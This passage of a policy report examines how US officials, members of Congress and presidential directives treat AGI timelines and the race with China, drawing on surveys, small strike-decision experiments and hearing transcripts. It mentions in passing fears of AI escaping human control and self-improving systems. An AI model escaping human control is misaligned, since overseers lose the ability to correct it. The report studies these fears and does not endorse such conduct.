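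Respondents had little faith in their own institutions. Asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and business. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Of the 42 who answered a separate set of questions on nuclear weapons, almost none thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

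Several respondents complained that the government lacks the staff and tests to check what AI companies tell it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, stressed the respondents' fear that depending on the companies for information would let the industry shape its own regulation. Without staff and tests, officials also can't check a claim of AGI for themselves, a problem that RAND's players raised too.

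Another respondent wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI", and many others made the same complaint. These complaints are indirect evidence about officials who did not take part. If the respondents are right, most of their colleagues feel much less urgency than they do. But specialists in most fields think everyone else neglects their subject, so the complaints may be somewhat exaggerated.

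### Whether shorter timelines go with greater alarm

IST has data on when each respondent expects AGI and how they answered questions on catastrophe, China and policy, so it could check whether people who expect AGI sooner are more alarmed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not report this comparison. They describe their analysis as primarily descriptive, and give totals for each question without breaking them down by timeline. IST has invited other researchers to work on the data. If all 111 people had answered the relevant questions, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly modest correlation of about 0.26.

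Even a strong correlation would not show that short timelines cause alarm. Part of the correlation would be automatic, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 is unlikely to see much chance of AI escaping human control by 2036. As with RAND's players, fear could also lead to short timelines, if people who already fear AI pick up those timelines from the warnings they read. Someone who works on AI risk may hear AGI forecasts and warnings about AI from the same people. Respondents who answered in July had also seen more powerful models than those who answered in May, which could have shifted both their forecasts and their fears. The China question mostly avoids the automatic correlation, but not the other problems.

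Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning timelines to 2,440 American adults, though they asked about jobs rather than security. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no timeline. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment. But shorter timelines generally did not raise it more than longer ones, and the forecasts did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

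UC Merced, Menon's university, reports in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more credible than a warning of imminent disruption.

If that is right, a nearer date can make a claim about a security threat both more urgent and harder to believe. In the earlier example of preventive war, a loss of power beginning in two years had a weight of 3.24, and one beginning in ten years had a weight of about 1.4. The two-year claim strengthens the case for attack more only if an official thinks it is at least 43% as likely to be true as the ten-year claim. An official who gave the ten-year claim a probability of 0.5 and the two-year claim 0.2 would have slightly more reason to attack over the distant threat.

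Menon and Zhang ran their experiment in March 2024, when human-level AI by 2026 probably sounded far-fetched to most people. A two-year forecast may be easier to believe now. Officials also have more reason than workers to act on a predicted date, since planning for future threats is part of their job.

### Deciding whether to strike China

Two write-ups describe small online experiments in which people decide, as president, whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. They are separate studies with similar scenarios but different samples and results.

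The first experiment had 42 participants from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, where many readers already worry about AI. They estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation on AI between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half, selected at random, read a crisis scenario first.

In the scenario, a Chinese AI system has begun rapidly improving itself. China intends to give it control of the country's systems, including military ones, within days or weeks. China seems to be hiding its position and delaying an international response, and no better intelligence will arrive in time. The president's national security team considers this a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommends an immediate preventive strike using all available capabilities. The participant must then approve or refuse the strike.

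About 38% approved the strike, which would be eight people in a group of 21. The advisers' unanimous advice pushes participants hard towards approval, yet 62% refused. A real president would probably hear at least one adviser object, and would certainly ask about China's nuclear weapons, which the scenario never mentions. A president would also have options between an all-out strike and doing nothing, such as a cyberattack or a call to Beijing. LessWrong readers may be more afraid of a self-improving AI than most people, or more familiar with the arguments against a strike, so it is hard to say whether a broader sample would have approved more often.

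The random assignment tested whether thinking about the crisis changed people's expectations of cooperation. Participants who had read the scenario rated all four kinds of cooperation as more likely. They put the chance of an agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI at 48%, against 39% in the other group, and the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19%, against 13%. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 25 tries.

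The second write-up reports two further experiments, with 39 and 40 participants in the United States. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. In the other, they decided whether to strike China, and 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to international cooperation, so the small effect in the LessWrong group may have been due to chance.

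If half of the 40 participants read the strike scenario, and they divided evenly by politics, the percentages represent nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time, but its true size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals would run from about 55% to nearly 100% for conservatives and from about 3% to 56% for liberals.

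Conservatives and liberals disagreed about the strike but gave similar answers about cooperation, so a poll only about cooperation would not have shown the largest disagreement in the sample. Across both American experiments, participants preferred a joint international project to a race, with average scores between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7. They agreed even more strongly that no country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, though most people would probably say the same about anything so powerful.

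These experiments do not show that the AI breakthrough made people willing to attack, because everyone who faced the decision had read about a breakthrough. The political gap may mostly reflect differences in how readily people use force or how much they trust military advisers. A researcher could measure the effect of the unanimous advice by giving half the participants a version in which the advisers disagree. Each version would need about 96 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 38% to 20%, which is well within the budget of an online survey.

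### What public opinion adds

Larger polls show that people can be alarmed about AI without treating it as urgent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser's Our World in Data article, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), quotes the question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Roser warns that small changes in wording or answer options can shift poll results substantially.

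Voters do not seem to prioritise this concern. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Officials could likewise tell a pollster that AGI might end civilisation but still spend their time on other issues, such as submarine budgets.

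Rivalry may change people's views of military AI more than fear of the technology does. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covers a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opposition fell when the pollsters asked respondents to suppose that another country was working on such weapons.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Hawkish respondents were more supportive, and so were those who see AI as risky, although Jungherr and his co-authors had predicted the opposite for the second group. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity, perhaps because a dangerous technology seems worse in an enemy's hands. If officials reason this way, warnings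 about AI could strengthen the case for building more of it. This finding too is only a correlation, however, and support for one's own army using AI does not imply support for bombing another country's data centres.

Analysts can't assume that officials would answer as the public does. Officials see classified intelligence, hear objections from colleagues and lawyers, and know that they may be held responsible for a war that goes badly. They have spent their careers in institutions that treat force as an ordinary tool of policy. Some of these differences would make officials more cautious than voters and others less cautious, so analysts can't estimate officials' views by simply adjusting the public's survey results up or down.

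Specialists and the public answer the same questions differently. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. Voters considered AI risks more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and were more eager to slow AI development. AI experts are not security officials, but the IST respondents seem to differ from the public in a similar way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, while 32% of IST's practitioners leaned towards safety over speed, although the two questions were not identical.

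Voters and officials may disagree about which country is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans named China as the more advanced country in AI three times as often as they named the United States, though many were unsure. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, by contrast, described Chinese models as closing the gap with American ones. Voters who approve a strike on China may therefore want to stop a rival they believe is ahead, while officials who approve the same strike may want to protect an American lead, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely reason for a war over AGI.

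## AGI language in Congress

Unlike survey respondents, members of Congress talk about AI without a researcher asking them to, and they do so on the record. Hearing transcripts also preserve what witnesses told them. Congress funds the agencies that would carry out sabotage or an air strike, writes export laws and questions the officials in charge, although it can't order such attacks itself. If more members come to believe that AGI is near and decisive, their language should change, and researchers can try to measure the change.

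### Counting mentions of AGI

A researcher has to start by choosing which documents to search. Hearing transcripts include witness testimony, floor speeches don't, and press releases contain only what a member's office wanted to publicise. A count that combines these sources can rise simply because their proportions have changed.

The choice of search terms matters just as much. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Anthropic's Jack Clark said that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. This was the shortest timeline anyone gave that day, but a search for "AGI" would miss it because Clark used the term "powerful AI" and never said "AGI".

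A search for "AGI" would also find many passages about tax policy, because the abbreviation also stands for adjusted gross income. Researchers would need to read a random sample of matches from each year to estimate what share are false, since that share may fall as Congress discusses AI more and rise when it debates a tax bill.

Suppose a search finds 500 matches in one year, of which 60% are false, and 900 the next, of which 30% are false. Matches grow by a factor of 1.8, but real mentions grow by a factor of 3.15, from 200 to 630. If Congress held 40 hearings on AI in the first year and 90 in the second, mentions per hearing rose only from 5 to 7. Suppose also that members, rather than witnesses, made 60 of the real mentions in the first year and 270 in the second, and that they endorsed a claim about AGI in 30 of their mentions in the first year and 90 in the second.

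| Measure | Year one | Year two | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw matches | 500 | 900 | 1.8 times |
| Real mentions | 200 | 630 | 3.15 times |
| Real mentions per AI hearing | 5 | 7 | 1.4 times |
| Members' mentions per AI hearing | 1.5 | 3 | 2 times |
| Members' endorsements per AI hearing | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 times |

A journalist could accurately report that AGI talk had tripled, and another that members were only slightly more likely to endorse the idea.

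Analysts should count witnesses' mentions of AGI separately from members' because committees choose their witnesses. A chair who invites three AI companies can add dozens of mentions to the record without any member having changed their mind. Analysts should sort members' statements into endorsements, doubts and bare mentions, and should do this separately for the claim that AGI is imminent and the claim that it will be decisive. A member who only reads out the title of a bill called the AGI Safety Act, for example, has made a bare mention. Because this sorting requires judgment, two people should code the same passages independently and compare their results.

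The figures also have sampling error. If the researcher reads only 100 matches from each year, each year's estimated share of false matches could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. The true rise in mentions per hearing could then be roughly 10% to 80%.

Even counting AI hearings is difficult. An online tracker called *Hearings* lists any congressional meeting with AI in its title or its committee's name. In May 2026 it included a hearing on packing the Supreme Court, because the House subcommittee responsible for courts also handles AI. The tracker's operators say their coverage is partial, so it also misses some AI hearings. Including irrelevant hearings makes AGI talk look rarer than it is, and omitting relevant ones makes it look more common.

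### Which members take AGI seriously

The available counts classify members of Congress rather than tally mentions of AGI. In January 2026 the LessWrong user zroe1 published *What Washington Says About AGI*, a study done mostly by language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about risks to humanity, and how much competition with China drove their views. The whole process costs about $300 to run.

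Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author concluded that "roughly 20" members took AGI seriously and named 21, about 4% of Congress: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, were mainly or only concerned about losing a race to China. Most of the members with the greatest fear for humanity were Democrats.

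China came up far more often than AGI. The author found that most members with a recorded position on AI considered relations with China when they discussed it, and that the most conservative members were more likely to consider only that. Many members evidently see Chinese AI as a threat but have said nothing about AGI, so concern about China can't be used to measure belief in AGI.

The study has serious weaknesses, several of which its author acknowledges:

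- The score for taking AGI seriously does not separate imminence from decisiveness. A member who expects an all-important AGI in 2050 could score as high as one who expects a modest one next year.
- Language models give noisy scores. The author spot-checked some but did not compare them systematically with human judgments.
- The list leaves out Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who told the House China committee in June 2025 that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower. It includes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, on the strength of very few statements.
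- The study is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether belief in AGI is spreading.

A commenter who works in policy added that members' public statements may differ from both their beliefs and their votes. A member can sound alarmed about AI and then oppose every AI bill, since any bill has flaws the member can cite as an excuse. Public statements can also understate concern, because some members may take AGI seriously in private but see no advantage in saying so.

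For a newer count, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a reporter found enough material to place 256 members in categories such as "positive" and "mixed". The reporter emailed every member to ask whether the placement was right, interviewed ten, received statements from 38 more, and adjusted the results. The published party figures add up to 255. The reporter calls the method inherently subjective, but members had a chance to correct their placements, which they did not have when zroe1 used language models.

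NOTUS found a striking partisan divide in members' attitudes to AI in general, while zroe1 found none in how seriously they take AGI. The two findings are compatible, because a Republican who welcomes data centres and a Democrat who fears for jobs could both think AGI is decades away.

### Who testifies, and what senators repeat

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how members of Congress get their ideas about AI. Leach analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Leach coded passages of one to six lines and looked for ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted.

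Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point gives the figure as ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight classed as industry, three as industry combined with academia or ethics research, and two as formerly in industry. The industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the mixed and former industry witnesses are included. Nobody on the list came from the armed forces or an intelligence agency, so senators heard about AGI mostly from people who build or study AI.

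Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in the national interest. Senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

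The order of events does not always support Leach's account of industry influence. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie is out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese AI with American values at the first hearing, long before an AI company's chief executive warned against the Chinese approach at the fifth. Senators may have absorbed these ideas from the industry earlier, or from the news. Leach also gives representative quotations rather than counts, so the study shows that senators repeated some of the industry's ideas but not how often.

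The belief that AI is inevitable matters most for security. Blumenthal thought that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. Experts had called for a pause, but he said he didn't expect one to happen. Someone who believes that superhuman AI is near and that nobody can stop it has ruled out mutual restraint. Blumenthal wanted rules for the companies, but a more hawkish senator could hold the same two beliefs and conclude that the United States had to build superhuman AI first.

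### Mitre's "wonder weapons"

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified about the possibility of imminent AGI to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, which helps oversee the Pentagon. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if, within a few years, a laboratory announced a model equal to a million elite programmers. He said the timing of AGI was uncertain but its arrival was plausible enough to plan for.

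The decisive "wonder weapon" that The Washington Times reported was only one of his five problems. The other four were that AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, help amateurs make dangerous weapons, or act as an independent entity beyond human control, and that the race to build it could make the world less stable.

Mitre's testimony only partly supports the idea that AGI would be decisive. A wonder weapon could give its owner a large first-mover advantage. But in describing gradual shifts, Mitre noted that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first, so a country could come out ahead without being the first to develop AGI. He also warned the subcommittee that beliefs about AGI's feasibility and first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology, and that misjudgments could lead to "preemptive strategies".

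The subcommittee received these ideas in written testimony, but that doesn't prove any senator accepted them. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, is one of the 21 members on zroe1's list. He may have taken AGI seriously because of witnesses like Mitre, or he may have invited such witnesses because he already took it seriously.

### Beall's two races

The transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing on 25 June 2025 shows much more clearly how members respond to such claims, because it includes their replies. The witnesses were Clark, defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

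Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, a familiar one with China for commercial, military and political advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligence no matter who built it. He wanted Washington to compete hard in the first race, and to consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed close.

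In his written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, Beall wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be necessary. He left both points out of his speech and softened "existential crisis" to "crisis". A researcher who searched only the spoken record would therefore underestimate how far Beall wanted to depart from an ordinary race with China.

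Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, embraced Beall's warning. He suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, and said that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. He recalled Beall as saying that a global crisis could follow "if we lose this race", and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had actually said that a crisis might follow if *any* nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one. Johnson's version left out the danger from an American superintelligence.

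Within an hour, Johnson had restated Beall's fear of the technology as a fear of China. He probably didn't intend to distort it. He was summarising from memory, and members of a committee that exists to study competition with China will tend to hear a warning about AI as a warning about China. But the two versions support different policies, because winning the race offers no protection if the danger lies in superintelligence itself.

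Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what "red line" the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall replied that the danger would start when an AGI-level system could build its own successors. Moran agreed and returned to the need to win. Neither man said what Washington should do if China crossed that line. Stokes tried to address this in a proposal, published 14 months later, for an exercise on when and how to intervene.

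Members proposed several remedies:

- *Beating China.* The chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted a bill to track advanced chips after their sale. Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and used the race to superintelligence to defend tax credits for clean energy, since AI needs electricity. Moran wanted more power on the grid and fewer obstacles for innovators.
- *Safety rules.* Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was preparing the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about compulsory outside checks on high-risk AI. Clark thought it was too early to decide.
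- *An agreement.* Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses of AI, though he also said that America had to win the race. Mahnken answered that the world was very far from such an agreement.

Witnesses and members wanted to slow China down, mainly by denying it chips, and nobody suggested sabotage or a military strike. Mahnken warned that data centres would become targets, but only as an aside at the end of an answer about whether too much attention to safety would slow America down.

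Clark repeatedly gave dates for powerful AI, usually late 2026 or early 2027, and told Moulton that it was hard to emphasise how short the timeline was. No member repeated a date, but several repeated that there was a race and that the matter was urgent. Torres made the day's clearest claim that AI would be decisive, and he gave no date for it. If this hearing is typical, members pick up a witness's sense of urgency more readily than the forecast behind it, and an official who has picked up only the urgency has no prediction to revise if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

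Clark himself was not entirely consistent about the date. When Tokuda asked about sharing the costs of infrastructure, Clark spoke of powerful systems arriving "in several years", and of a conversation about their social effects in three or four years. Members could have come away with different ideas of when to expect such systems.

Even at this hearing, only four of the fourteen members who spoke mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name: Krishnamoorthi, Torres, Tokuda and Neal Dunn of Florida. The others asked about espionage, jobs, propaganda, state laws and data centres. Members said "AGI" nine times and witnesses said it twice. Krishnamoorthi accounted for five of the members' nine uses, all in his opening statement. He illustrated AGI with a clip from *The Matrix* before any witness had spoken.

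Mahnken, the most sceptical of the three witnesses, stressed how uncertain the contest was. He worried more that Chinese commanders would start a war because they wrongly believed AI could win it than that they would be right about AI. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, replied that the United States needed to be equally realistic about its own expectations. This brief exchange was the closest the committee came to discussing the danger of either side holding false beliefs about AI.

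Observers judged the hearing differently. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, said the members' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable months before, though it found the focus on beating China unsurprising. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a LessWrong post, praised much of Clark's testimony but complained that he repeatedly passed up chances to tell members important things. Both were looking for signs that Congress had understood the risks of AGI, but the hearing also contained plenty of signs of hostility to China.

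### From the race with China to the fear of AI

By early 2026, members of both parties habitually described AI development as a race with China that the United States must win. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) treated as routine a January statement by Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that the country was in an "AI arms race with China". That month Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that such words were already losing their impact.

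Members cited the race in arguments about many different policies. Roll Call reported that Guthrie's remark came during work on a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Another member used the race to argue for more coal, and a third to argue for new energy sources to supply data centres. Democrats used it to criticise the Trump administration's export policy. None of these arguments requires AGI. Guthrie is on zroe1's list of members who take AGI seriously, as someone concerned only with losing to China. A language model could easily misclassify this kind of talk as a belief about AGI.

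Race framing does not require a finish line. According to Sen. Banks's office (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that the United States and China were in an "indefinite race", which America could lead by keeping its chips from China. That view is nearly the opposite of the decisiveness claim, which holds that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. It supports permanent export controls but gives nobody a reason to strike before a particular moment.

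Moolenaar's opening statement at a later hearing of the China committee again focused on chips and theft, the South China Morning Post reported. In written testimony to the committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan argued that China was pursuing a different approach to AI. If he is right, members who assume that Beijing is racing to build AGI may be preparing for the wrong kind of competition.

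Sanders drew the opposite lesson from the companies' forecasts. In a Senate speech in February, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he quoted Amodei's view that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He also quoted the head of Microsoft's AI division, who expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders acknowledged that the companies might be exaggerating, but thought Congress should listen. He rejected the race with China, saying nobody should want to be first to build an AI that destroys the planet, and proposed a moratorium on new data centres.

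Sanders repeated the predicted dates for AGI that the China committee had ignored, because he wanted to slow American companies down. He treated a short timeline as a reason to fear the technology and the people selling it, and China hardly figured in his argument.

Republicans could combine both fears. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House Oversight roundtable in April where Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in running this AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall, again a witness, this time warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on security. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill everyone but still wanted the government to fund safety research.

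The fear grew much louder in September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing irresponsibly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Rozen reported for Reuters that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from company staff, including some who seldom engaged forcefully with AI. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were touting new proposals.

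The dozens of members who proposed regulating AI outnumber the 21 on zroe1's list in January, but the two figures don't show a trend. A member can propose regulation without believing that AGI is near, and has good reasons to propose something in the week of a scandal. The reaction is better evidence of how a warning spreads. Common Dreams reported that Sanders quickly took up Coxon's statement, said that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and gave this as his reason for a bill to ban superintelligence.

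Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar evidently accept that superintelligence would be as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, but they propose to act first against people in the United States.

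Others preferred milder measures. Gold's sources thought that only a safety bill from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that members returned from their summer recess to urgent warnings, with little agreement on whether or how to intervene.

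On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. In his spoken testimony (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he gave AI companies about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. He too described a race to superintelligence, but he named Anthropic and OpenAI as the competitors. Senators who accepted his account would have had more reason to regulate two American companies than to threaten Chinese data centres.

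### Briefings outside the record

Much of what members hear does not appear in transcripts. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff and helped citizens send them over 195,000 messages. In September Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), published before the event, listed the planned speakers as including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

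In August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar's office announced that he and 18 other members had asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (*Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*). Such hearings would put more of the companies' claims on the record, and researchers could compare those claims with what members said afterward.

Private conversations also make it harder to tell who influenced whom. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi spoke about AGI before any witness did, but when he questioned Clark later that morning, he mentioned something Clark had told him at a previous meeting. Counting who used the term first therefore does not show whether he raised it independently.

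## AGI in national strategies, laws and government action

Lawyers and rival agencies usually argue over a national strategy or regulation before a government publishes it, so its wording is more deliberate than a senator's reply at a hearing. The text also commits someone to act, and researchers can compare that commitment with what happened next. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes preserving a general technological advantage over China from racing to build one decisive system. A government can try to preserve a general advantage without believing anything in particular about AGI.

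### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The commissioners took AGI to mean AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to superintelligence, and it makes the claim that AGI would be decisive much easier to believe.

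The commission can only advise. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general lead over China.

Congress has not set up the programme. The closest federal project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes it as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI and strengthen American leadership. Like the commission, Trump's order drew an analogy to the Manhattan Project, comparing the mission to it in urgency, but the order did not adopt the commission's goal of acquiring AGI. Private companies still pay for the largest American AI systems.

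Trump has made a version of the claim that AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't mention AGI or give a date. A president can evidently believe that AI will decide the contest with China without accepting, or even considering, a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Strategies and presidential directives

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, came out in October 2024, a few weeks before the commission's report. It was mainly about "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Biden ordered tests of whether such models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. These instructions applied to whichever models were most capable at the time, so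 they made sense regardless of when AGI might arrive.

In January 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days, with the goal of American "global AI dominance". The order, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, takes its definition of AI from an existing law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. It is broad enough to include spam filters and other software from the 1990s, even though the order uses the language of a decisive contest.

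The AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It mostly proposed to win by removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American AI to allies. Trump signed orders on data centre permits and AI exports the same day. The plan did not make leadership depend on who reaches AGI first. Its race has no end point, like the "indefinite race" that Brian Mast later described.

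The White House's late 2025 National Security Strategy gives AI a smaller place, grouping it with biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. In their March 2025 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That date is the target China set in 2017 for leading the world in AI, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

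In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum NSM-25 with a new directive, NSPM-11. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls AI "among the most transformative technologies for national security in American history". It criticizes the earlier memorandum for burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and leaving the armed forces dependent on single vendors. These criticisms are about buying and using AI, and an official could share them regardless of when, or whether, they expect AGI.

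An executive order that Trump had signed three days earlier shows more urgency. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the order lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before their launch, under a voluntary framework for testing cybersecurity risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists tasks from the same order with 30-day deadlines, including improving cybersecurity for the Pentagon's information systems. Washington can move fast on AI, but these deadlines concern hacking by models that already exist or are about to launch.

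Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June directives as a shift from leaving American companies fairly free to taking a more "custodial" stance towards them. This shift didn't require a change of attitude towards China.

The US government's vocabulary became much harder to interpret in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella (2026) quoted Trump in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* as saying the technology is "not artificial, it's super", and found that some agencies still used the old term.

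In official documents written before this order, "superintelligence" probably referred to AI far beyond human ability, but in later ones it may refer to a chatbot. A count of official uses would therefore rise sharply in late 2026 even if no official's views had changed. The change could also confuse foreign governments. A Chinese analyst who reads that Washington is protecting its "super intelligence" may reasonably wonder whether the United States already has AI far beyond human ability.

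### The Pentagon's steering committee

The most explicit mention of AGI is in S. 2604, a bill about studying it that senators introduced in 2025. The bill would have required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have led the committee, and its members would have included the armed services' vice chiefs and the under secretary for intelligence. These officials are much more senior than most of the players in RAND's games.

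The committee was to study how AI might develop into AGI, how far adversaries had got, and what AGI could do for the armed forces. It would also write a strategy for adopting AGI and paying for it, and develop "counter-AGI strategies" against adversaries. These could range from better network defences to sabotage, and the bill's sponsors left the choice to the committee.

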